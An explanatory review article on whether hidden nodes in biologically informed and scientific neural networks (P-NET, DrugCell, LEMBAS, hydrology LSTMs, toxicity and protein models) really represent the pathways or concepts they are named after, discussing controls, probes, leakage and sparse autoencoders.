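The shared vocabulary can also mislead. One of DrugCell's top processes for the cancer drug trametinib was "labyrinthine development", which normally refers to the growth of the placenta. The team was puzzled until they looked at the genes listed under that term, many of which belong to a signalling pathway that trametinib blocks.

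## Do nodes built to stand for something actually stand for it?

A hidden node's name and the genes that can influence it come from a pathway database, but training determines how those genes affect the node's value. A node called "DNA repair" receives input from genes involved in DNA repair, but its value doesn't necessarily rise when a cell repairs more of its DNA. Researchers have checked such nodes by retraining networks, shuffling the outcomes or the connections, and planting signals and errors in known places.

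### What the wiring leaves open

Most visible networks encode only which genes belong to which pathways. Selby and colleagues criticise this because it often ignores direction and regulation. For example, the protein made from *MDM4* blocks p53, but in a pathway that contains both *MDM4* and the gene for p53, the mask has a 1 for each, and nothing requires their weights to have opposite signs. Some builders allow only positive weights so that a node cannot flip its sign. In a network that takes gene activities as inputs, that rule would wrongly make high *MDM4* activity count towards high p53 activity.

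P-NET, the prostate cancer network, also contains hidden nodes that stand for nothing. Some branches of the Reactome database have fewer levels than the network has layers, so the builders filled the gaps with dummy nodes. Selby and colleagues point out that each dummy node applies a nonlinear function, so it alters the signal passing through it.

The weights are even less constrained when two nodes receive the same information. Suppose nodes A and B both have the value $x$, and the output $w_A x + w_B x$ should equal $x$. Any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect prediction. One training run might end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next with 0.1 and 0.9. A biologist who chose the node with the larger weight would study A after the first run but B after the second.

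Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, produced this effect in a small simulated gene network. When no two nodes were redundant, the node importance scores matched the simulated signal. When two hidden nodes shared the predictive genes, one node's score tended to be high when the other's was low (correlation of −0.79 across replicate networks).

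Their remedy was dropout. Suppose that training switches each node off half the time and doubles its value the rest of the time. The average squared error is then

$$x^2\big[(w_A + w_B - 1)^2 + w_A^2 + w_B^2\big].$$

The penalty is now $0.82x^2$ for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but only $0.5x^2$ for two weights of 0.5, so training favours an even split. In the simulation, dropout made the two nodes' scores stable and highly correlated. But the even split comes from the training method, not the biology, so B would still get half the credit in every replicate even if only process A were active in the cell.

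Fortelny and Bock found two other problems. First, ordinary training did not separate nodes with several predictive genes from nodes with only one. They fixed this by also switching off random inputs. Second, hubs, the few proteins or pathways with very many connections, have more chances to pick up something predictive, whatever their role in the cell. In the network for the T cell receptor, a protein that immune cells use to detect threats, most hidden nodes could receive information from only a small fraction of the genes, while hubs could receive it from many more.

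The same network also computes in the opposite direction from the cell. In the cell, the receptor activates signalling proteins, which activate transcription factors, which switch genes on and off. The network starts with the activity of those genes and works back to the receptor, so a node named after a signalling protein at best estimates that protein's activity from its later effects.

### Retraining P-NET

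Wolfgang Esser-Skala and Nikolaus Fortelny applied these tests to published models in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*. They reviewed 25 visible networks and found that researchers had trained only one in replicates and compared only one other with a shuffled-outcome control.

Researchers retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. The replicates predicted about as well as the published network, and many nodes kept similar importance scores, but others changed considerably. In layers 5 and 6, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the replicates. A second model, DTox, which predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between its replicates' importance scores ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of networks with the same wiring and data had nearly opposite scores.

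Averaging over many replicates deals with this instability, but a stable score can still be misleading. Esser-Skala and Fortelny randomly reassigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" among the patients and trained another 51 networks. As expected, these networks did no better than guessing on new patients. Yet their node importance scores were consistent across replicates and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real data. Scores from networks trained on random labels could therefore predict about a quarter of the variation in the real scores.

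In a second control, at the opposite extreme, the researchers gave every gene a mutation and extra copies in all metastatic tumours, and neither in any primary tumour. Each gene then predicted the outcome perfectly, so any differences between the nodes' scores had to come from the wiring. The scores differed clearly and reproducibly, and their correlation with the real scores was 0.25. The top nodes in the real data scored far higher than they did in this control, but many lower-ranked nodes scored about the same or lower.

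In both the original and shuffled networks, a node's importance score tracked how many other nodes can pass information to it, directly or indirectly, and how many of the network's shortest paths run through it. P-NET's adjustment for heavily connected nodes doesn't remove this bias, because it counts only direct connections, and indirect ones can also raise a node's score.

### Correcting the importance scores

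To remove the wiring's contribution, Esser-Skala and Fortelny average each node's score over the replicates and subtract its average score under shuffled outcomes. They first put the two sets of scores on the same scale by quantile normalisation, which replaces the highest score in each set with the average of the two highest scores, then does the same for the second-highest scores, and so on. Here is how it works for three imaginary nodes:

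| Node | Real outcomes | Shuffled outcomes | Real, rescaled | Shuffled, rescaled | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Node B looks fairly important in the real network, but it scores even higher when there is nothing to learn, so its corrected score is negative.

In P-NET, the gene *AR* keeps a high positive score after the correction. It encodes the receptor for male hormones, which are central to prostate cancer. The score for *MDM4*, the gene that P-NET's builders tested in the laboratory, also stays positive. The score for *TP53* becomes negative, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute to the gene's many functions and connections.

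*TP53* may still matter in prostate cancer despite its negative score after the correction. A gene can have many connections in the database because it matters in many diseases, including this one. The correction shows only that the gene's high score in P-NET is not evidence of its importance, since its connections alone would produce a high score.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Before correction, the node importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that the scores partly reflected something other than the particular cancer. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. The corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, but not necessarily more accurate. Subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, and different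 cancers may spread by some of the same processes, so accurate scores might still be correlated. To establish that the correction improves accuracy, researchers would have to show that it ranks the right nodes higher, as it seems to do for *AR*.

This bias can also affect input-output explanations. A gene node's score in P-NET comes from the attributions for its inputs, so those attributions favour well-connected genes. In a fully connected network, the wiring gives no gene this advantage.

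### Does it matter which genes go where?

If biological wiring helps a network find real processes, the network should outperform a randomly wired control. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, reviewed 20 pathway-based models and tested the 15 whose code and data were available. For each model, they built a control by assigning genes to pathways at random while keeping the number of genes in each pathway the same, and trained both versions on 20 different splits of the data.

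The random version did significantly better in three models, and there was no significant difference in the other 12. The three differences were small on average. For PathDNN, which predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs, the random version explained 80.6% of the variation and the biological version 80.1%. Each PathDNN network had about 160,000 training examples, so a shortage of data can't be the whole reason biological wiring fails to help. For MPVNN, another of the three, which predicts survival, results varied widely by cancer: random wiring was much better for colorectal cancer and much worse for liver cancer.

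Caranzano and colleagues also varied the number of connections in five models, without using any biology. The number implied by the pathway database never worked better than the best alternative, and in two models it worked significantly worse. They conclude that visible networks may benefit mainly from having few connections. They suggest that important genes may be missing from the databases, that pathways may change during disease, and that single nodes may combine several unrelated signals. If nodes do combine signals, a pathway's name would describe only part of what its node represents.

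They then compared explanations from the biological and random versions of each model. DeepKEGG predicts whether cancer will return. Of the 100 most important inputs in its biological version, 21 were known tumour genes, compared with 20 in the random version. In a model of Alzheimer's disease, both versions gave significantly more importance to known Alzheimer's genes than to others. For two further models, the rankings from the two versions had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56.

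These comparisons rank inputs, so they don't test the pathway nodes directly. Testing them this way would be hard, because a node that receives random genes has no pathway to be compared with. The results do show that a visible network can find known disease genes even when its pathway names are meaningless, so finding such genes is not evidence that the names are right. The correlations are harder to interpret because Caranzano and colleagues, who call them moderate to strong, don't report how well two biological networks with different starting weights agree. A correlation of 0.56 would be high if those networks correlated at only 0.6, but if they correlated at 0.95, it would mean that changing the wiring had altered the ranking a great deal.

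### The conflicting results for P-NET

Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about P-NET. They reproduced its published results with both the original code and their own, then shuffled its connections, and found that the shuffled networks predicted significantly worse. Caranzano and colleagues included P-NET in their tests and found no significant difference. The two teams used different methods:

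| | Pedersen and colleagues | Caranzano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Division into training and test patients | One, fixed | 20 different ones |
| What changed between runs | Starting weights, 30 times | The patients in each group |
| Patients in each test | 102 | About 200 |
| What the shuffle preserved | The total number of connections | Also the number of genes in each pathway |
| Measure of accuracy | Area under the precision-recall curve | Area under the ROC curve |
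| Result for random wiring | Significantly worse | 0.887 to 0.896, against 0.899 for the real wiring |

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen metastatic tumour a higher risk score than a randomly chosen primary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The precision-recall curve shows what fraction of the tumours labelled metastatic really are, as the network finds a larger share of the metastatic ones.

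The fixed division probably explains part of the conflict. Pedersen and colleagues retrained 30 times on the same patients, which showed that the difference was larger than the variation due to starting weights, but not that it would recur with other patients. In Caranzano and colleagues' tests, P-NET's AUC typically varied by more than 0.02 from one division to another, while the real and random versions differed by at most 0.012.

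How they shuffled the connections may matter too. Half of P-NET's pathways contain 28 genes or fewer, but a few very large ones bring the average to more than 50. A shuffle that preserves only the total number of connections would give most pathways roughly the average number of genes, so it would remove the small, specialised pathways as well as the biology. Pedersen and colleagues may therefore have measured the benefit of having pathways of different sizes. But all three random versions of P-NET that Caranzano and colleagues made scored slightly lower than the real one, so the biology may still help slightly. To settle the question, someone would have to run both kinds of shuffle on the same divisions of the data and compare them with the same measure.

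Pedersen and colleagues also compared P-NET with networks that use a different source of biological knowledge, a map of which genes interact in prostate tissue. One of these was nearly as accurate as P-NET overall, but for 50 of the 102 test patients its estimated risk differed from P-NET's by at least 10%. Each design made some of the same errors in all 30 retrainings, so comparing replicates of one design can't reveal them.

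### Planting a signal in the data

Nobody has a complete list of the genes and pathways that a good explanation should find in real tumours. Miller and colleagues, from P-NET's own group, therefore created a test with a known answer. They took real mutation data, divided the patients into two groups at random, and made mutations in one gene more common in one of the groups. Whenever P-NET could distinguish the groups better than chance, it ranked that gene first.

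P-NET's gene rankings were misleading when its predictions were close to chance. A gene ranked higher the more often it was mutated, even if it did not differ between the groups. P-NET also missed strong effects in very rare mutations, such as those carried by one in a thousand patients in the unaltered group.

In the group's artificial datasets, 10,000 samples were enough for P-NET to make predictions from genes that differed only in how they varied together. It recovered about 80% of these genes when there was no other signal, but only 60% when other genes differed strongly in their averages, because it could already predict well from those genes. A low importance score may therefore mean only that the network had an easier way to predict the outcome.

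Miller and colleagues then added patients' inherited gene variants to the real prostate data. P-NET's predictions did not improve, but *BRCA2*, in which inherited mutations are known to contribute to metastasis, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes. Miller and colleagues see this as a sign that extra data can improve an explanation without improving prediction. When they used only inherited variants, including rare ones that disable a gene, *BRCA2* ranked first. But P-NET predicted poorly from these variants alone, and their simulations suggest that rankings from a network that predicts poorly deserve little trust.

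These simulations support P-NET's rankings of genes when it predicts well. They do not test the pathway nodes, because the planted signals were in genes. Researchers could test these nodes by making the outcome depend on the combined activity of one pathway and checking whether its node ranks above those of other pathways that share some of its genes.

### Planting errors in the wiring

Databases contain mistakes, and a false connection could make a node respond to something unrelated to its name. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training removes such connections from LEMBAS, a network that simulates signalling inside cells. Each hidden node in LEMBAS stands for a signalling molecule, and each connection stands for a known interaction.

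They added 100 random false connections to the network, trained it, and compared the weights of the false connections with those of the real ones. Their measure is the relative residual area, or RRA. It compares the areas above two curves, which show what share of the false and the real connections have weights below each size. The area above such a curve equals the average size of the weights, so

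$$\text{RRA} = \frac{\text{average size of the false connections' weights}}{\text{average size of the real connections' weights}}.$$

If the false connections average 0.02 and the real ones average 0.05, the RRA is 0.4. An RRA of 0 means training removed the false connections completely, and an RRA of 1 means their average is the same as that of the real ones.

Nordenstorm and colleagues used two sets of measurements from macrophages, a type of immune cell, and one artificial dataset. They trained 50 networks on each dataset at each of three strengths of L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero. The RRA was below 1 in seven of the nine conditions. The two exceptions were the two weaker strengths on the larger macrophage dataset, and one of these gave the best predictions for that dataset. A scientist who chose the most accurate network for that dataset would therefore have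 chosen one that didn't favour real connections over false ones.

The penalty also can't remove a false connection that carries the same signal as a real one, because the sum of squares is smallest when the two share the weight equally, just as dropout splits it between redundant nodes. And training can't restore a real interaction that is missing from the database, because LEMBAS keeps all unlisted connections at zero.

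In the artificial data, where the researchers knew the true weights, networks with a lower RRA tended to have weights closer to the true ones. The correlation was −0.379, so the RRA accounted for only about 14% of the variation. The data also came from LEMBAS itself, which made the task easier than with a real cell. Nordenstorm and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model. The RRA is also relative, so a network can score well even if it removes many real connections, as long as it removes false ones more strongly.

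A low weight doesn't show that an interaction is false either. Selby and colleagues describe ParsVNN, a simplified version of DrugCell that uses up to 90% fewer genes and predicts better on five datasets. The genes it drops may still play the roles the database records, even though they aren't needed to predict the outcome.

### The verdict of the largest review

Selby and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and conclude that no study has conclusively shown the values of named nodes to be "both data-driven and shaped by the inductive bias", here meaning the biological wiring. Shuffling the outcomes can test whether the values depend on the data, and randomizing the wiring can test whether they depend on the biology. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used shuffled outcomes to test importance scores, and the top nodes in P-NET partly passed. Caranzano and colleagues used random wiring to test accuracy and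 the ranking of inputs, and most models showed no benefit from the biology. None of these studies applied both controls to the values of the pathway nodes.

The verdict is fair, and most of the 86 papers could not have overturned it. Of these, 56 compared their network with other kinds of models, 54 with neural networks that use no biology, and 22 with other visible networks. These comparisons mostly concern accuracy, and giving a node the wrong name does not make a network less accurate. The review is more positive about the wiring's effect on prediction and cites Pedersen and colleagues' result as a sign of its value, but that value looks less certain after Caranzano and colleagues' tests.

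The verdict is that the names are unproven, which does not show that they are wrong. The review, which covers papers up to 2024, counts P-NET's laboratory results as emerging evidence that named nodes can lead to discoveries. But passing both controls would not prove the names right either. A node could depend on the data and on the biological wiring and still have its sign reversed, and ruling that out requires measuring the pathway.

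### Labelled nodes can carry extra information

Concept bottlenecks use such measurements as labels during training. The labels prevent a node's sign from being reversed, because a reversed node would not match them. The node can still carry information beyond its concept, which is called leakage.

Suppose that a node should report whether a skin lesion has streaks, and that streaks are equally common in harmless lesions and melanomas. The node gives these values:

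| Lesion | Harmless | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| No streaks | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Streaks | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A node for "streaks" can identify them correctly in every lesion when values above 0.5 count as "streaks", while its exact value also reveals the diagnosis. The rest of the network can then diagnose every lesion correctly from this node, even if the presence of streaks is unrelated to melanoma. If a doctor confirms that a lesion has streaks and sets the node to 1, the extra information is lost and the diagnosis may get worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives this as the reason correcting a leaky node can reduce accuracy.

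The same paper measures leakage as the accuracy that a network achieves beyond the best possible prediction from the true concepts. If half the lesions are melanomas, the true concept allows 50% accuracy and the leaky node 100%, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage through information instead. If $I(C;Y)$ is the amount of information that concept $C$ provides about outcome $Y$, a node with values $\hat{C}$ leaks information about the outcome when

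$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y).$$

In the example, the true concept provides 0 bits about the diagnosis and the node provides 1 bit. A node can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the exact value for streaks might reveal the lesion's colour.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage in a whole set of nodes. It ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the outcome and starts with the least correlated ones. If the nodes for these concepts predict the outcome much better than the true values do, the nodes contain information other than their concepts.

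One remedy is to round each node to 0 or 1 before making the prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes networks that do this. Rounding would remove the leak in the example, but it would also discard information when a concept comes in degrees, as pathway activity does. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports another theory, that nodes leak because there are too few of them to hold everything the prediction needs. Some builders therefore add unnamed nodes for the rest. This may keep the named nodes cleaner, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction. Some visible networks have a similar gap where genes connect directly to the output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that without any such bypass, accuracy can fall substantially.

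A low leakage score doesn't always mean that concept nodes explain a model's prediction either. *Measuring What Matters* compared four designs, each trained once. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the outcome, and the leakiest design scored 0.108. The ECBM design scored only 0.002, which means its concept nodes carry almost no extra information about the outcome. But ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so those nodes don't explain how it reaches its prediction.

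Noise in scientific measurements makes leakage harder to detect. Suppose a biologist trains a node to match laboratory measurements of process $a$ and finds that the node predicts growth better than the measurements do. The node may contain information about growth that is unrelated to process $a$. But if the measurements are noisy, the node may instead be a better estimate of process $a$ than they are, because it combines evidence from several genes. To check the second explanation, she could repeat the measurement several times in a few cells and see whether the average moves towards the node's value.

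## Can meaning be found in hidden nodes that were trained without it?

Most scientific networks have neither connections taken from a database nor hidden nodes trained to match laboratory labels. Researchers train them only to predict an outcome, then look inside for something that corresponds to the amount of stored snow or a toxic chemical group. When they report success, they may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They may mean that the amount of snow can be worked out from the hidden nodes, that the network uses this information to make its predictions, or that they learned something about snow that nobody knew before.

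### Reading a known quantity from the hidden nodes

The simplest method is to record every hidden node on many examples and find the one that correlates best with the quantity of interest. *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) describes such a test on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads measurements day by day and carries a list of hidden values forward as its memory. This LSTM learned to predict river flow in a simulated catchment from the weather, without any data on snow or soil water. Some of its hidden nodes rose and fell with the simulated snowpack and soil water, but the agreement was "not very high" even for the best matches.

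Choosing the best of many nodes makes a match look stronger than it is, especially for seasonal quantities such as snow, which will correlate with any node that distinguishes summer from winter. The method also misses quantities that a network spreads over several nodes. For example, Network B, the second network for the imaginary cell, has one node for the sum $s = a + b$ of the two processes and one for their difference $d = a - b$. If the processes vary independently and by the same amount, $s$ has a correlation of 0.71 with both $a$ and $b$, so no single node closely matches process $a$.

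A probe solves this problem by combining nodes. The scientist measures process $a$ in some cells and finds the weights that best predict it from the hidden values:

$$\hat{a} = w_1 s + w_2 d + c.$$

In network B, this gives two weights of 0.5 and a constant of 0. For the cell with $s = 5$ and $d = 1$, the probe returns 3, which is correct. She then tests the probe on cells she did not use to fit it.

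Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, explains a version for concepts that are either present or absent, called a concept activation vector. A researcher collects images with and without the concept, records the hidden activity for each, and fits a boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary. The researcher can then add a little of the vector to the hidden activity and see whether the prediction changes. Freiesleben warns that the vector may represent something other than the concept it is named after. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange".

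### What a probe can find in a network that has learned nothing

A probe for a rare concept can have high accuracy without detecting that concept. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, trained a network on 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece a human player would move, then trained probes on its 384 hidden nodes. A linear probe for whether White was in check was right 95% of the time. But White was in check in only 4.7% of positions, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have done just as well. Allen therefore also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of checks that the probe detects with the share of its "check" predictions that are right. A perfect probe scores 1, and this one scored 0.09. The best of the more complex probes scored 0.15.

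Allen considers the result much better for material advantage, meaning which player has the more valuable pieces. The linear probe was right 77% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.86. But White was ahead in 76% of positions, so always answering "yes" would be right 76% of the time and give the same F1 score, $2 \times 0.76 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.86$. The linear probe therefore provides almost no evidence that the information is present. The complex probes provide some, since they were right 81% of the time.

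A complex probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with random labels. In a biological version, a scientist would give every gene a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only memorise them. If it scores 90% on a real property and 85% on the random labels, most of its success on the real property could also come from memorisation.

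Even a simple probe can succeed on an untrained network. Suppose four hidden nodes add up the activities of the cell's four genes with random weights, so that $h = Wx$. Unless the weights happen to be redundant, the scientist can undo the mixing with $x = W^{-1}h$. Process $a$ is $x_1 + x_2$, so it is also a weighted sum of the hidden values, and a linear probe can recover it exactly from a network that has never received any data on growth. The nonlinear functions in real networks make the recovery less exact but often preserve much of the information. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of learning only if it is clearly higher on the trained network than on an untrained one.

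A scientist has to intervene to show that the network uses the information. In network B, she can remove the information about process $a$ (called ablation) by subtracting the probe's value of 3 from both nodes. This blocks the process, and the output falls from 6 to 0, as it should. If the output had stayed at 6, the information would have been present but irrelevant to the prediction.

### Why one node responds to unrelated things

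Ordinary training doesn't make a network represent different things in different nodes, and dropout even encourages it to spread each one across several nodes. A network may also have more things to represent than it has nodes. Suppose a network with two hidden nodes has to distinguish three rare processes, $p$, $q$ and $r$. It could represent $p$ by setting its nodes to (1, 0), $q$ by (0, 1) and $r$ by (1, 1). The first node would then respond to both $p$ and $r$, even if they had nothing to do with each other. Only (1, 1) is ambiguous, because it could also mean that $p$ and $q$ are active together, but this seldom happens if both are rare. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

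A sparse autoencoder tries to reverse it. This is a second network, which rewrites the hidden activity $h$ as a longer list of features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and then reconstructs the original activity $\hat{h}$ from that list. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|.$$

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. For the activity (1, 1), the autoencoder could switch on the features for $p$ and $q$, with a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ (times $\lambda$), or the feature for $r$ alone. Builders usually fix the length of each feature's direction so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling, and the penalty for $r$ is then 1.41 (times $\lambda$). The autoencoder therefore uses $r$, which is usually right, but in the rare cells where $p$ and $q$ are both active, it would switch on $r$ even though that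 process is absent.

A person or a language model still has to name each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing a description. Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new inputs. But a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found features that scored about as well as those from trained models, a result cited in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). A likely reason is that a random network still passes on patterns in its input. A word such as "snow" produces characteristic activity in any network, trained or not, and the autoencoder can turn that activity into an easily described feature.

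### Freiesleben's case against concepts in single units

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that humans don't use. But he objects to the popular belief that they store each concept in its own unit, meaning a single node or, in an image network, a channel (a set of nodes that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture).

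Some of the evidence for that belief comes from images that a computer generates to activate one unit as strongly as possible. For one unit, the images resembled cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on the settings. Freiesleben objects that people tend to see familiar things in ambiguous images, and that these images don't show how the unit affects the prediction.

A more systematic method, network dissection, compares the part of an image that activates a unit with the part that people have marked as, for example, an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. In the paper that introduced the method, a unit counted as a detector if it scored above 0.04, so two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only about eight. The best examples in the paper scored about 0.3. Even with this low threshold, only about a quarter of the concepts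 matched any unit in ResNet, the image network that the researchers considered the most interpretable, while up to 37 units matched "airplane".

These units also do poorly on his second condition. When researchers removed units, the network's accuracy on the related class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben also cites experiments in which researchers used a training penalty to discourage units from specialising in one class. This could even improve accuracy, while encouraging specialisation reduced it, so a network evidently doesn't need specialised units to predict well.

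Freiesleben makes a strong case against reading concepts off single units. His conclusion that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm is weaker. If the units back one another up, removing all of them could do a lot of harm even though removing any one would do little. His argument also mostly doesn't apply to probes and sparse autoencoders, which look for concepts in combinations of units. He says he would change his mind if he saw a network whose individual units are active when human concepts are present, and where removing those units removes the concepts from the network's predictions.

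### Soil moisture and snow in river networks

Hydrologists have looked for meaning in hidden nodes for over twenty years. In 2003 Wilby and colleagues reported that the nodes of a small network corresponded to fast flow, slow flow and soil saturation. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) examined LSTMs in two catchments, one with snow, and found internal patterns consistent with what hydrologists qualitatively expect. An LSTM suits the problem because its memory can fill and empty over time, much as soil and snow store and release water.

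The largest test is by Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from a year of daily weather and fixed facts about each catchment, such as its soil type. They then trained linear probes to estimate the moisture of four soil layers from the network's 64 memory values, using the same weights for every catchment. The median correlations with the reference data were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 for the upper three layers and 0.77 for the deepest. The probes tracked changes in soil moisture over time well but did not capture which catchments were wetter on average. A nonlinear probe captured these differences better.

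Lees and colleagues had to restrict the snow probe to the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. When they trained it on all 669, its weights shrank to zero and it detected nothing. In the snowy catchments, the median correlation was 0.84. They take this to mean that the probe explains 84% of the variation in snow, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 71%.

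To check that the soil probes weren't picking up coincidences, Lees and colleagues retrained them with the memory values of a different catchment, and again with the data shifted by 180 days. The correlations for the unaltered data differ slightly here from the main results:

| Soil layer | Correct catchment and time | Wrong catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
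| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The network clearly has information about the particular catchment and time. The memory values of the right catchment account for 81% of the variation in the second layer, but those of the wrong catchment still account for about 58%. Much of the match therefore comes from weather and seasons that catchments across Britain share.

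Lees and colleagues go further and conclude that the LSTM predicts flow for physically plausible reasons. They argue that training would not have produced these memory values unless they helped to predict flow, and that learning the real physics is easier than learning separate coincidences for hundreds of catchments. They also got similar results after retraining the network from other random starting weights. However, soil moisture depends largely on recent weather, and an LSTM with random weights also retains some information about recent weather, so some of the correlation could exist before training. Lees and colleagues did not probe an untrained LSTM, so they cannot say how much training added. They also did not remove the soil-moisture signal and check the predicted flow. Rain runs off wet ground faster than dry ground, and a network that uses soil moisture should stop predicting this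 difference when the signal is removed.

The reference data for soil moisture are also indirect, because they come from a physical model that computes soil moisture from weather, not from sensors in the ground. Probes trained on satellite estimates instead reached a median correlation of 0.64. The satellite estimates and the physical model had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so it isn't clear how well a perfect probe should match either.

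Hydrologists already knew that soil and snow store water, and Lees and colleagues say their method cannot find unknown processes, because a probe needs a known target. They hope discoveries will come from the memory values that match neither soil nor snow. Most older hydrological models already include soil moisture and snow, yet LSTMs often predict better, so the LSTMs' advantage may come from something else, such as how people manage reservoirs.

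### Toxic groups in molecules

*Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* (Walter, Webb and Gillet, 2024) compares explanations based on hidden nodes with input-output explanations. Walter and colleagues used 7,662 compounds that laboratories had tested for whether they cause mutations in bacteria. The network's inputs record which small groupings of atoms a molecule contains, and it has one layer of 512 hidden nodes. In the main experiment, they replaced the laboratory results with labels from Derek Nexus, expert software that flags known toxic groups of atoms, called alerts, so they knew which atoms a correct explanation should highlight.

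To find out what a node responds to, they searched for molecular fragments that fit both the compounds that activated it most strongly and the inputs with the largest weights. In a network trained on the laboratory results, one node responded to both azides, which contain three nitrogen atoms in a row, and acridine, a molecule made of three fused rings. Conversely, in the network trained on the expert labels, 213 of the 512 nodes responded to fragments containing the aromatic nitro group, a well-known cause of mutations.

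The fragments from all the nodes covered 101 of the 102 alerts in the training data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there were 39,164 fragments and a fragment counted as covering an alert even if it was larger than the alert. The number can't be interpreted without knowing how many alerts the same procedure covers in an untrained network.

For the hidden-node explanation of a single prediction, Walter and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the nodes, then shared each node's score among the atoms of its matching fragments. For the input-output explanation, they applied integrated gradients to the inputs. The table shows how well each explanation ranked the atoms in the alerts above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing:

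| Median score | Input-output explanation | Hidden-node explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Over compounds, expert labels | 0.964 | 0.935 |
| Over alerts, expert labels | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Over compounds, laboratory results | 0.905 | 0.883 |
| Over alerts, laboratory results | 0.848 | 0.814 |

Walter and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better and that they complement each other, since each did better on some alerts. That is fair for the expert labels, but the input-output explanation did slightly better on both measures for the laboratory results, which toxicologists would normally use. For many compounds, the hidden-node explanation also discarded more than 80% of the nodes' positive scores, because those scores went to fragments that the compound didn't contain.

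With a single hidden layer, a node's contribution to the output is its value multiplied by its weight, so the network clearly uses these nodes. But if a node responds to both azides and acridine, its contribution doesn't show which of the two the network found. When Walter and colleagues added a second hidden layer, many of its nodes responded to toxic compounds in general, or to harmless ones, so looking at them revealed little more than the prediction did. The experiment was designed to test a method against toxic groups that chemists already knew, not to find new ones.

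### Features in protein and genome models

Sparse autoencoders have a better chance of finding something new because, unlike probes, they don't need a known target. Biologists have applied them to large networks that learn from protein or DNA sequences by predicting missing or upcoming letters. In InterPLM (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs, covering up to 143 concepts. By the same standard, at most 46 of the model's own nodes per layer matched a concept, and these covered only 15. This is good evidence that the information is present in the model and that examining single nodes misses most of it.

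Simon and Zou also changed the values of features, which altered the sequences the model produced. This shows that a feature can influence the output, which a match with a database cannot show. The features could also suggest annotations missing from protein databases. Such a suggestion comes closer to a discovery, but it is a hypothesis until someone checks it by other means, such as an experiment on the protein.

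Evo 2, a genome model from 2025 trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, reportedly has features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists had already described all of these, but the model learned them from unlabeled DNA, and a feature that reliably marks viral DNA could help to annotate a new genome. To learn about viruses from the feature, a biologist would have to study the cases where it disagrees with existing annotations, because those are either errors or discoveries.

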